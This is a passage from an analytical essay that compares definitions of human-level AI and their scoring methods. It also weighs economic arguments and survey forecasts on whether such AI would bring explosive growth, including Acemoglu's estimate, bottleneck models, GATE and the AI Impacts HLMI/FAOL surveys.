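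If any score is zero, M(p) is also zero for every *p* at or below 0. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which is why the paper reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of zero. A replacement 100 times smaller would have given about 10% for the same scores. The 24% figure is less sensitive to this choice and would be about 22% without any replacement.

As outside support for the 24% figure, Fourati notes that it is closer than 58% to the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles (about 10% and 18%). This is weak evidence, because another hard benchmark would have given a different percentage, and the puzzles don't test long-term memory, which accounts for most of the drop from 58% to 24%.

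The choice of average matters to forecasters because it changes the apparent speed of progress. OpenAI released the two models about 2.4 years apart. A straight line through the plain averages reaches 100% in early 2029, while one through the coherence-based scores reaches it in 2036. Neither line is a serious forecast. A third of the gain in the plain average came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where GPT-5 already has full marks, while memory storage, retrieval and speed did not improve at all. The coherence-based score would rise sharply if developers improved memory storage, GPT-5's only zero. Raising it to 30% would lift the plain average from 57% to 60%, but Fourati's coherence-based score from 24% to about 54%.

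### The brilliant amnesiac

Henry Molaison could hardly form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet two years later he scored an above-average 112 on an intelligence test. An AI system that was unable to form new long-term memories but had full marks on the other nine abilities would have an arithmetic mean of 90%, a geometric mean of zero and a coherence-based score of about 38%.

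This system isn't AGI under the definition, which requires a score of 100%. That seems right for many purposes. The system could give excellent advice on any problem that fits into one sitting, but an employer would have to explain the job to it again every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a similar system and call it functionally impaired despite its high total. How hard it would be to add the missing memory is a separate question.

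A system with a perfect memory and no hearing gets the same three scores as the amnesiac, because each formula treats the ten abilities alike. Yet being deaf does not mean that a physicist lacks general intelligence. Fourati argues that a system needs a sufficient level of every essential ability, which is plausible, but neither Fourati's formula nor a plain average identifies which abilities are essential. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total, which is probably the best remedy. A forecaster who needs to predict the date of a single event could add a minimum score for the abilities that matter to the question, such as 80% on memory storage.

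Strict averages also depend on how finely the tester divides up cognitive abilities. GPT-5 scored zero on distinguishing the sounds within words, on rhythm and on musical judgement. It still got 60% for auditory processing because it earned full marks for speech recognition and part marks for its voice. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean *within* auditory processing would have been close to zero. If the strict method were applied at every level, a tone-deaf AI would score at or near zero for general intelligence. The plain average has a milder version of the same problem, since following a beat is worth one point, the same as planning.

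### Which human

The meaning of "human-level" also depends on which humans AI is compared with. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which compares AI with *skilled* adults, meaning those who have the skill in question. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks, a category that includes learning new skills.

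Aguilera Briones (2026) compares rival definitions in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* and notes that frontier language models rank as Emerging on the DeepMind scale. The Competent level corresponds to what most people had previously meant by AGI, and no public system had reached it when the scale appeared.

The restriction to skilled people makes a large difference. Suppose the task is to translate a Portuguese contract into English.

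| Reference person | What the AI has to match |
|---|---|
| Median adult | Almost nothing, since most adults in the world cannot read Portuguese |
| Well-educated adult | Also very little, unless that adult happened to study Portuguese |
| Median skilled adult | The work of a middling speaker of both languages |
| 99th percentile of skilled adults | The work of an excellent professional translator |
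| All experts together | The best translator's work, and the best work in every other field |

No human meets the last standard. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude it because they want to test for what one educated person can do, not for everyone's combined knowledge. Other definitions are close to it. Kokotajlo forecasts the arrival of AI that matches the top experts in each field. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in AI Impacts surveys, requires machines to do every task better than human workers and to meet a condition on cost.

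A modest standard such as the median becomes demanding when it applies to all ten abilities at once. Half of all people are above the median on any one ability, but if the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The real share is larger because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Still, an AI that reached the median on every ability would be more versatile than most people.

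The "well-educated adult" standard that Hendrycks and colleagues use varies by task. Fluency tasks, such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute, are held to the level of a typical well-educated adult. Full marks for the matrices require the 90th percentile of the human population, and the top grade in an Advanced Placement exam corresponds to roughly the 80th percentile or better of those who take it. Geometry includes problems from school mathematics competitions. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not just somebody with a degree. Most university graduates would presumably fall short, so the bar is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests.

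Aguilera Briones applied several definitions to the claim that existing AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based purely on task performance. The CHC-based definition also requires breadth, so it did not support the claim. Both compare AI with a well-educated adult, but the claim refers to "many tasks" where the definition refers to "all ten abilities". Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so other raters might disagree on individual definitions, but this discrepancy is easy to see.

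### Matching people without copying the brain

A system can in principle reach 100% without working anything like a brain. DeepMind's researchers make it a principle of their scale to rate what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly do the same. For example, they score image generation by the picture alone, although a person needs a pencil or a camera to make one and an AI system computes it directly. A cognitive threshold of this kind requires only matching human performance, though forecasters sometimes equate the difficulty of replicating human cognition with the difficulty of reproducing the brain's mechanisms.

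But Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept correct answers that rely on "capability contortions", their term for strengths that cover up a missing ability. Their main example is memory. A developer can paste weeks of notes into the text that a model reads at the start of each session, or connect the model to a searchable archive. Hendrycks and colleagues object that long inputs take a lot of computation and stop working as the material accumulates, and that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning from experience. They would apparently accept a built-in module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

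Suppose a firm builds a filing system into its model. The model writes notes during each conversation and reads the relevant ones before the next, and after a week it recalls the story, follows the user's preferences and carries out the spreadsheet procedure. If only performance counts, it should get the ten points for long-term memory. To refuse them, a tester would have to classify the files as an external tool, but the files could be as much a part of the product as the weights. A fairer way to address the worry about cost and scale is to make the test harder, with six months of experience instead of a week. If the filing system passes that too, the remaining objection is about mechanism and doesn't belong in a definition of ability.

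Krakauer argues that testing a tool-using model without its tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. This is a fair point about usefulness, but some psychological tests do forbid writing, and the human scores on those tests come from people working under that rule. Testers can allow or forbid tools, as long as they apply the same rule to people and models. The CHC-based definition forbids search when testing common sense and recall of facts, but allows it for questions about current affairs.

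A system can pass a test by memorising the answers without being able to solve new problems. Suppose one program solves Raven's matrices by trying thousands of possible rules on each puzzle until one fits, which no human does, and another has memorised the answers to every published puzzle. Both get full marks on an old test, but only the first can solve new puzzles. To detect memorisation, Hendrycks and colleagues keep two sets of matrices private and recommend that testers reword questions or replace them with similar ones.

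### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Psychologists give people short tests because the results predict much more than performance on the test. A person who solves difficult matrix puzzles will probably also learn a new job quickly. This inference is based on a century of data about humans and may fail for machines. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination that would be very strange in a person. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has long argued that enough training data can produce skill at a task without any general ability to reason.

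Krakauer tests part of this worry by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests, using scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Fewer than half of the model-benchmark pairs had a published score. Among the 19 models with scores on each of five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, a single factor explained 90% of the variation, which at first sight suggests a stronger general factor in machines than in people.

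Much of this factor may have nothing to do with general intelligence. Developers design each model to beat its predecessors at everything, so newer models score higher on all kinds of tests. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time, the share of variation that one factor explained fell to 77%. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies train with the well-known benchmarks in mind. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a similar factor that explained about 66% of the variation in a larger sample of 591 models. Krakauer reports that they interpret it as achievement, which is closer to accumulated knowledge than to the ability to solve new problems.

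The factor may also be weakening. On the same five benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as companies stopped simply making the same kind of model larger and began to develop different strengths. But each group contains only seven models, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of the difference. Later models that reason at length before answering showed signs of a second factor, but only four of them had enough scores, and Krakauer could not confirm it statistically. The analysis does not cover models released in 2026.

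This evidence does not show that human tests are valid for machines. Factor analysis also could not detect the most important gap in the table of ten abilities, which is memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. A score that is the same for every model cannot correlate with anything, so a factor analysis will show a strong general ability even in systems that cannot store memories.

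Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their definition does not rely on such correlations. They test ten abilities separately because success at one may not imply success at another, and many of their tests sample the ability directly. For example, a system that accurately retells a story after a week has remembered it, regardless of how other systems score. Psychologists also dispute whether the general factor in people is a real mental capacity or only a statistical summary, but the tests are useful either way.

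This reply is convincing for memory, speech recognition and reading, but weaker for matrices, card-sorting puzzles and school exams, because tasks such as completing patterns of shapes have little practical use in themselves. Points on these tests are meant to show that the system can handle *other* unfamiliar problems, and nobody has yet established that they show this for machines. Until somebody does, a forecaster who expects an AI with full marks for reasoning to cope with a new job needs evidence from tasks that resemble the job.

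## Whether human-level ability and economic transformation imply each other

If AI with all the abilities of an educated adult would soon transform the economy, a forecaster's choice between a cognitive and an economic threshold would matter little, because the two dates would be only a few years apart. The argument that it would do so has five premises:

1. AI systems can do nearly all the tasks that people do for pay.
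2. They do these tasks reliably, and for less than people cost.
3. Firms and governments put them to work.
4. The tasks that people still do don't hold back total output.
5. The extra output pays for more machines and better technology, so growth keeps speeding up.

Someone can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. A forecaster who gives each of the five an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, is giving all five together only about a 33% chance. The conditions also depend on the economic threshold, since growth of 30% a year almost certainly requires output to feed back into machines and technology, whereas TFP growth of 3% a year might not.

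### From abilities to tasks

The ten abilities in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and bodily movement, so a system that scores all 100 points might still be unable to lay a brick. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 published forecasts, one of which assumes that cognitive work accounts for about 60% of wages, which would leave about 40% for physical work.

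Tasks that people find difficult, such as chess, have long been easier for machines than what a toddler does without thinking, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this observation to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo by assuming that some physical tasks are essential to growth. If computing power eventually grows without limit, people keep some of this work only if at least one essential task would take infinite computation to automate. If computing power levels off, people can also keep some of it when an essential task would take a very large but finite amount of computation.

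The infinite case is hard to believe, since a brain controls a pair of hands with finite resources. An AI with an engineer's abilities could help design robots, and could direct untrained people through an earpiece until the robots were ready. But somebody would still have to build the robots and the factories that make them. If an AI gets full marks on a cognitive test, machines are therefore more likely to take over physical work, but the score can't be used to predict when.

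### Reliability, cost and Acemoglu's calculation

AI Impacts' definition of HLMI already includes the premise about cost. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't mention price, so Scholar would meet it even at $20,000 an hour. If that price halved every year from 2031, it would reach $50 in about 2040. Errors also cost money. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time, so whoever uses it has to pay someone to check the work.

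The best-known estimate of how much AI will save on such tasks is very low. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, a method based on a result called Hulten's theorem. He takes his inputs from other people's studies:

- AI could affect 20% of the work done in the US, weighted by wages.
- Within ten years, firms could profitably use it for 23% of that work. This figure comes from a study of computer vision.
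- In two experiments with AI assistants, the average saving on labour costs was 27%. Because labour is only part of what firms pay for, he converts this to 14.4% of total costs.

The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, or 0.0066. TFP would be 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. (An earlier version of the paper had 0.71%, which is the source of the often-quoted 0.07.)

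Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn because success is easy to recognise. He assumes that at most 73% of the affected tasks are like this and that savings on the rest are a quarter as large, which reduces the gain to 0.53%. GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP because firms would invest more. On his main estimate, without the adjustment for harder tasks, GDP would rise by about 0.9% to 1.2%.

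Much of the disagreement with Acemoglu is about his inputs. Cunningham reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points *a year*, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu also leaves out the possibility that AI changes how science works, which he considers unlikely to matter much within ten years.

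None of his inputs is based on AI that matches an educated adult. The experiments measured what people gained from the assistants of the early 2020s, and the 23% figure depends on most of the affected work remaining too expensive to automate for a decade. He is forecasting what happens if AI stays well short of human-level ability, so his result is weak evidence against the claim that human-level AI would transform the economy.

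### Adoption by firms

Even cheap, reliable AI has no economic effect until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that widespread use will take decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Laboratory progress can speed up invention without speeding up the other two stages much. A hospital, for example, cannot safely rely on a diagnostic system just because it did well in tests. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed about two thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to shift towards specifying what AI should do and supervising it, so that even very capable AI would spread no faster than organisations could adapt.

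*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites Danish evidence that fits this view. Workers adopted chatbots quickly, but the effects on their earnings and recorded hours were small in the first years.

AI at the level of an educated adult might spread faster than earlier technologies, though. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electric motors, and a motor couldn't help with the redesign. An AI system that can learn a job could join a firm much as a new employee does, by reading its manuals and asking colleagues questions, and could also help rewrite the firm's procedures. If existing firms were slow to adopt AI, new ones could start with AI workers and undercut them. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from technologies without these abilities, so it applies better to Clerk than to an affordable Scholar.

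Legal and liability barriers are harder to get around. A new firm can't undercut the courts by offering AI judges. Where a licence or signature has to belong to a person, AI adoption depends on legislators, however good the system is.

Slow adoption can delay fast growth or prevent it. Suppose AI eventually multiplies output by ten. If all firms wait 20 years and then adopt it within ten, growth averages 26% a year during those ten years. If they adopt it gradually over 40 years, growth averages only 6% a year and never reaches a threshold of 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about gradual adoption, so it casts doubt on whether growth will ever be explosive as well as on how soon.

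### Tasks that hold output back

Computers have become far better at one kind of task without making the world proportionally richer. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide what to compute. Jones calls the tasks that limit overall output "weak links", and other economists call them bottleneck tasks.

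A simple model shows how much they can matter. Each task has a share of total costs, with the shares adding up to 1, and a productivity that starts at 1:

output = 1 / (sum of share ÷ productivity).

Output also starts at 1. If AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the tasks, their terms fall to zero and the other half still contribute 0.5. Output is then 1/0.5, so it only doubles. Most of that gain comes early, since output already rises by a factor of 1.8 when AI is just ten times as productive as people at those tasks. If AI becomes infinitely productive at 95% of the tasks, output rises to 1/0.05, or 20 times its original level.

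These results assume that workers stay at their old tasks even when machines do them for almost nothing. If half of the tasks are fully automated and all displaced workers move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many workers. Output is then 1/(0.5 ÷ 2), or 4 times its original level. With 95% automation, each remaining task has 20 times as many workers and output rises 400-fold.

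| Tasks perfectly automated | Output if workers stay | Output if workers move | Average annual growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 3.5–7% |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 6 times | 5–10% |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times | 8–17% |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | 16–35% |

The higher figures are based on the optimistic assumption that displaced workers are as good at their new tasks as the people already doing them. A former accountant may need years to become a competent electrician and may never become a surgeon, so the true figures probably lie between those in the two columns.

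The model also assumes that more of one task can partly make up for less of another. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels however many engines there are, automating half of them would not raise output until workers moved to the other half, and output would then double.

For small changes, this formula agrees with Acemoglu's calculation. If 4.6% of tasks become 14.4% cheaper, the gain is 0.67%. If instead AI does all cognitive work, 60% of the total, at a fifth of the old cost, the gain is 92% even if nobody changes jobs. Over ten years, that is 6.8% a year, about a hundred times Acemoglu's rate. Both results use essentially the same arithmetic but differ in their assumptions about what AI can do and how cheaply.

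Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate a much richer bottleneck model from US data. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so the economy gains whenever machines take over a task from people. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar they gave, about half of past economic growth came from automation.

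In Jones and Tonetti's model, bottlenecks delay most of the gains. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results from their paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the model's much faster scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, objects that even this is too slow. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

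In theory, bottlenecks don't always prevent explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent growth model in which output can still accelerate without limit if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Firms also have an incentive to remove bottlenecks. As other tasks become cheap, a growing share of the economy's spending goes to the tasks that only people can do, so a firm that automates one of them can earn a great deal.

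The bottleneck objection is much stronger against AI that can do 80% of tasks than against AI that can do everything. If AI matches people at every task, including physical ones, human labour is no longer the limit on any task. Output could still depend on land, minerals or the time experiments take, and on services that customers or the law reserve for humans. These limits may be serious, but Jones's comparison with transistors is not evidence about them, because the limit in that case was human decision-making.

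### From higher output to faster growth

Multiplying output by 20, or even 400, is a one-off gain. Growth keeps accelerating only if output can buy more of whatever produces it. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argues that for most of history, more output could feed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop stopped when richer families chose to have fewer children. If AI systems can replace human workers and researchers, the loop could start again, because output can buy more AI systems.

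A calculation shows what this requires. If labour is fixed and capital earns a third of income, doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 26%. If machines can do all the work, doubling their number doubles output. In such an economy,

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation.

If firms invest a quarter of output, each $3 of capital produces $1 of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually, the economy grows 3.3% a year, about the current world rate. Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth if machines remain as expensive as today's capital.

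But better technology now raises the growth rate itself. If output per dollar of capital doubles, growth rises to 11.7%, and another doubling takes it to 28.3%. To reach 30%, the average dollar of capital would have to produce about $1.40 of output a year. A $30,000 robot that did $45,000 worth of work a year would be productive enough, but the average also includes mines, power stations and buildings. People who expect explosive growth should be able to explain why capital as a whole would pay for itself that quickly.

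*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, considers whether AI could eventually automate everything but too slowly to produce explosive growth. They assume that full automation multiplies output by 100, which is less than 10% growth a year if spread evenly over 50 years. Automation would take that long for technical reasons only if some tasks were easy and others needed many orders of magnitude more resources.

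Even then, the gains might not be spread evenly over time. If AI takes over one percentage point of tasks each year in the simple bottleneck model, and workers stay employed, going from 50% to 51% raises output by 2%, while going from 95% to 96% raises it by 25%. Bottlenecks therefore slow growth early on but make it faster as automation nears completion. For this reason, Erdil and Besiroglu find it hard to construct a scenario in which full automation is possible but explosive growth does not happen. The argument depends heavily on full automation, since it gives little reason to expect explosive growth if people permanently keep the last 10% of tasks.

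The research organisation Epoch AI has built these mechanisms into a model called GATE. Potlogea and Ho (2025) present it in *AI and explosive growth redux* as an attempt to bring economists and AI specialists together. According to Cunningham, GATE's default settings give growth of 30% a year by 2035, and growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. This is consistent with the table above, where automating half of tasks only doubles output, because growth rates depend on how quickly automation spreads as well as how far it has spread. If AI went from automating 20% of tasks to 30% in a single year, the simple model would give growth of 14% that year if workers stayed put and 31% if they moved.

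GATE is better evidence that such growth is possible than of when it will happen. *GATE* (2025), the paper that describes the model, acknowledges that the model uses a single constant for how far AI and human labour can substitute for each other, and that it leaves out regulations reserving work for people such as lawyers and judges. The model also implies that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, around a fifth of gross world product. Actual investment was far lower. Erdil, the paper's lead author, has said that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

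### What forecasters expect from rapid progress

Economists and AI specialists often have different systems in mind, so we learn little about the later premises by comparing their forecasts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem by describing the AI in advance. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the general public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

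Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, and then forecast the US economy under each:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs. Robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
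- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days and writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The rapid scenario therefore assumes that AI meets the ability and cost conditions for most tasks, but respondents still had to judge adoption, bottlenecks and feedback.

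Economists gave the slow scenario 39% on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. These are their median forecasts of annual growth, with those of the other groups (AI experts here are the company employees and policy researchers together):

| Group | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
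| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median is close to 30%. Economists also expect TFP growth of 2.5% a year by 2050 under rapid progress, which is below even the productivity threshold of 3% to 5%. Their range is wide, however, and the median economist gives a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s will exceed 7%. By contrast, Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put roughly even odds on explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour.

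Economists' most common reason was slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, and mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

Taken at face value, these forecasts imply very slow adoption or very severe bottlenecks. In the rapid scenario, AI can do most tasks at or below the cost of human labor by about 2030. The economy in 2050 is 25% larger than in the economists' all-things-considered forecast, which already includes some benefit from AI. In the simple bottleneck model, perfectly automating 20% of tasks is enough to produce a 25% gain, even if no worker changes jobs.

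Respondents may not have fully imagined the scenario. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues think respondents may have stuck too closely to past growth rates. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (about 3%) completed the survey, and only two of the economists in the final sample came from the group chosen for being well known. The forecasts are good evidence that many economists don't think human-level ability implies economic transformation, but weaker evidence that those economists are right.

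### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Cunningham holds that economists and AI specialists disagree about growth mainly because they expect different AI. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", he wrote, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote and dispute. If he is right, better evidence about AI progress should bring the two groups' forecasts together, but it won't if they disagree instead about what the same AI would do to the economy.

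To test this, they fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts and pooled the results. They then divided the total variance, a measure of how spread out the possible growth rates are, into four parts:

| Source of variation in economists' growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
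| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts, rather than from disagreement between them. About 98% of the disagreement for 2030 is about growth within a given scenario, meaning that economists who expect the same AI still forecast different growth rates.

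Karger and colleagues raise the objection that respondents who accepted the same scenario may have pictured different systems. A respondent who imagines highly capable software but clumsy robots will forecast less growth than one who imagines both working well, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, imagining faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. The researchers also had to drop between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because they were mathematically inconsistent.

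A more serious limitation is that disagreement about AI progress can greatly affect growth forecasts only if people expect AI progress to greatly affect growth. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds 0.8 percentage points to growth, the gap between 6.7% and 20% changes expected growth by only about 0.1 points. If it raised growth from 3% to 30%, the same gap would change expected growth by 3.6 points. The 0.3% in the table therefore partly reflects the economists' shared belief that rapid AI progress would not change growth much, which advocates of explosive growth reject.

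Cunningham's view fits the published models better than it fits the survey. In his comparison, the extra annual growth from AI ranges from 0.07 percentage points in Acemoglu's paper to 30 in GATE, with 18 in a paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Several of the low estimates, such as those from the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, use inputs close to Acemoglu's, including his figure that firms can profitably automate 23% of affected tasks. For their estimate, Korinek and Suh assume that AI automates everything within 20 years. These studies describe very different AI systems, so their results could differ this much even if the researchers agreed about economics.

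Both kinds of disagreement therefore seem real. Better AI should lead people who use Acemoglu's method to raise their inputs, and therefore their estimates. But it might have little effect on economists who already assume rapid progress and still forecast 3.5%. Changing their minds would require evidence about adoption and bottlenecks.

### Transformation without a complete mind

Transforming the economy does not logically require human-level ability. Steam engines and power looms helped transform it without any of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test. It is less clear whether AI could do so while lacking some abilities that every adult has.

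A collection of specialised systems might be enough to transform the economy, even if no single system were versatile. If they handled 80% of tasks between them, the simple bottleneck model gives at least a fivefold rise in output. Over 20 years, that would mean growth of 8% a year, which would probably exceed the productivity threshold. For growth to average 30% a year, the systems would have to take over those tasks in about six years, or in about 12 if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks.

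This works only if the systems have different weaknesses. A program that cannot see can pass an image to one that can, but pairing two programs that both forget everything overnight does not give either a lasting memory. A missing ability can also affect almost every job, so the amnesiac AI that averages 90% across the ten abilities might not be able to do 90% of paid work. Employers might reorganise some jobs around the gap, for example by keeping written records of every decision and correction, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much of the economy they could reorganise this way.

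AI that automates research could transform the economy with a narrower set of abilities. It would not need to follow a beat or comfort a patient, and Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI explicitly includes it. But research would have to speed up a great deal. If technology now raises TFP by 1% a year, and ten times as much research effort multiplies that rate by only the square root of ten because much of the work is duplicated, TFP would grow by 3.2% a year, barely above the lowest productivity threshold. Growth would then slow again as good ideas became harder to find, unless research effort kept growing.

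Research also has bottlenecks. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites work by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, who find that better prediction can speed up discovery, but that scientists still need to test hypotheses and need the capacity to run experiments. If experiments take a fifth of a project's time and AI cannot shorten them, the project would be only five times as fast even if AI did everything else instantly.

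AI research is a special case because its product is better AI. A system that could not form memories might still help engineers design a successor that could. AI with all of an adult's abilities might then arrive before the first system had much effect on the economy, and a forecaster who expected incomplete systems to transform the economy first would be wrong. But AI research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time, so this outcome is far from certain.

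Kokotajlo's worry that AI could do great damage before growth accelerates also applies to incomplete systems. Jones argues that weak links may bring forward AI's risks while delaying its benefits, because breaking one link can break a chain. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

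## How the wording of a question moves the forecast

Two questions that describe almost the same event can produce forecasts decades apart, even when similar people answer them. The clearest evidence comes from four surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked some of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labour (FAOL).

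*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys and gives the wording of both questions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines can do every task without help, to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every job, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people can. Respondents to both questions are instructed to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Neither question is therefore about AI's measured effect on the economy, although the FAOL question may sound as if it is.

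These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts collected the most recent answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies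 now publish less at these venues.

The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by December 2024. The forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in December 2024. In 2023, AI Impacts also began inviting researchers from six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the old and new venues. Respondents changed their forecasts for particular abilities much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later.

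### Why the gap is puzzling

In every survey, respondents have put full automation of labor (FAOL) more than half a century later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do all the tasks that make up every job. FAOL could arrive sooner, since some tasks are not part of anybody's job.

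AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Random groups of that size should have much the same beliefs on average, so the gap must come from something in the questions. Respondents' backgrounds make a much smaller difference. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everybody else.

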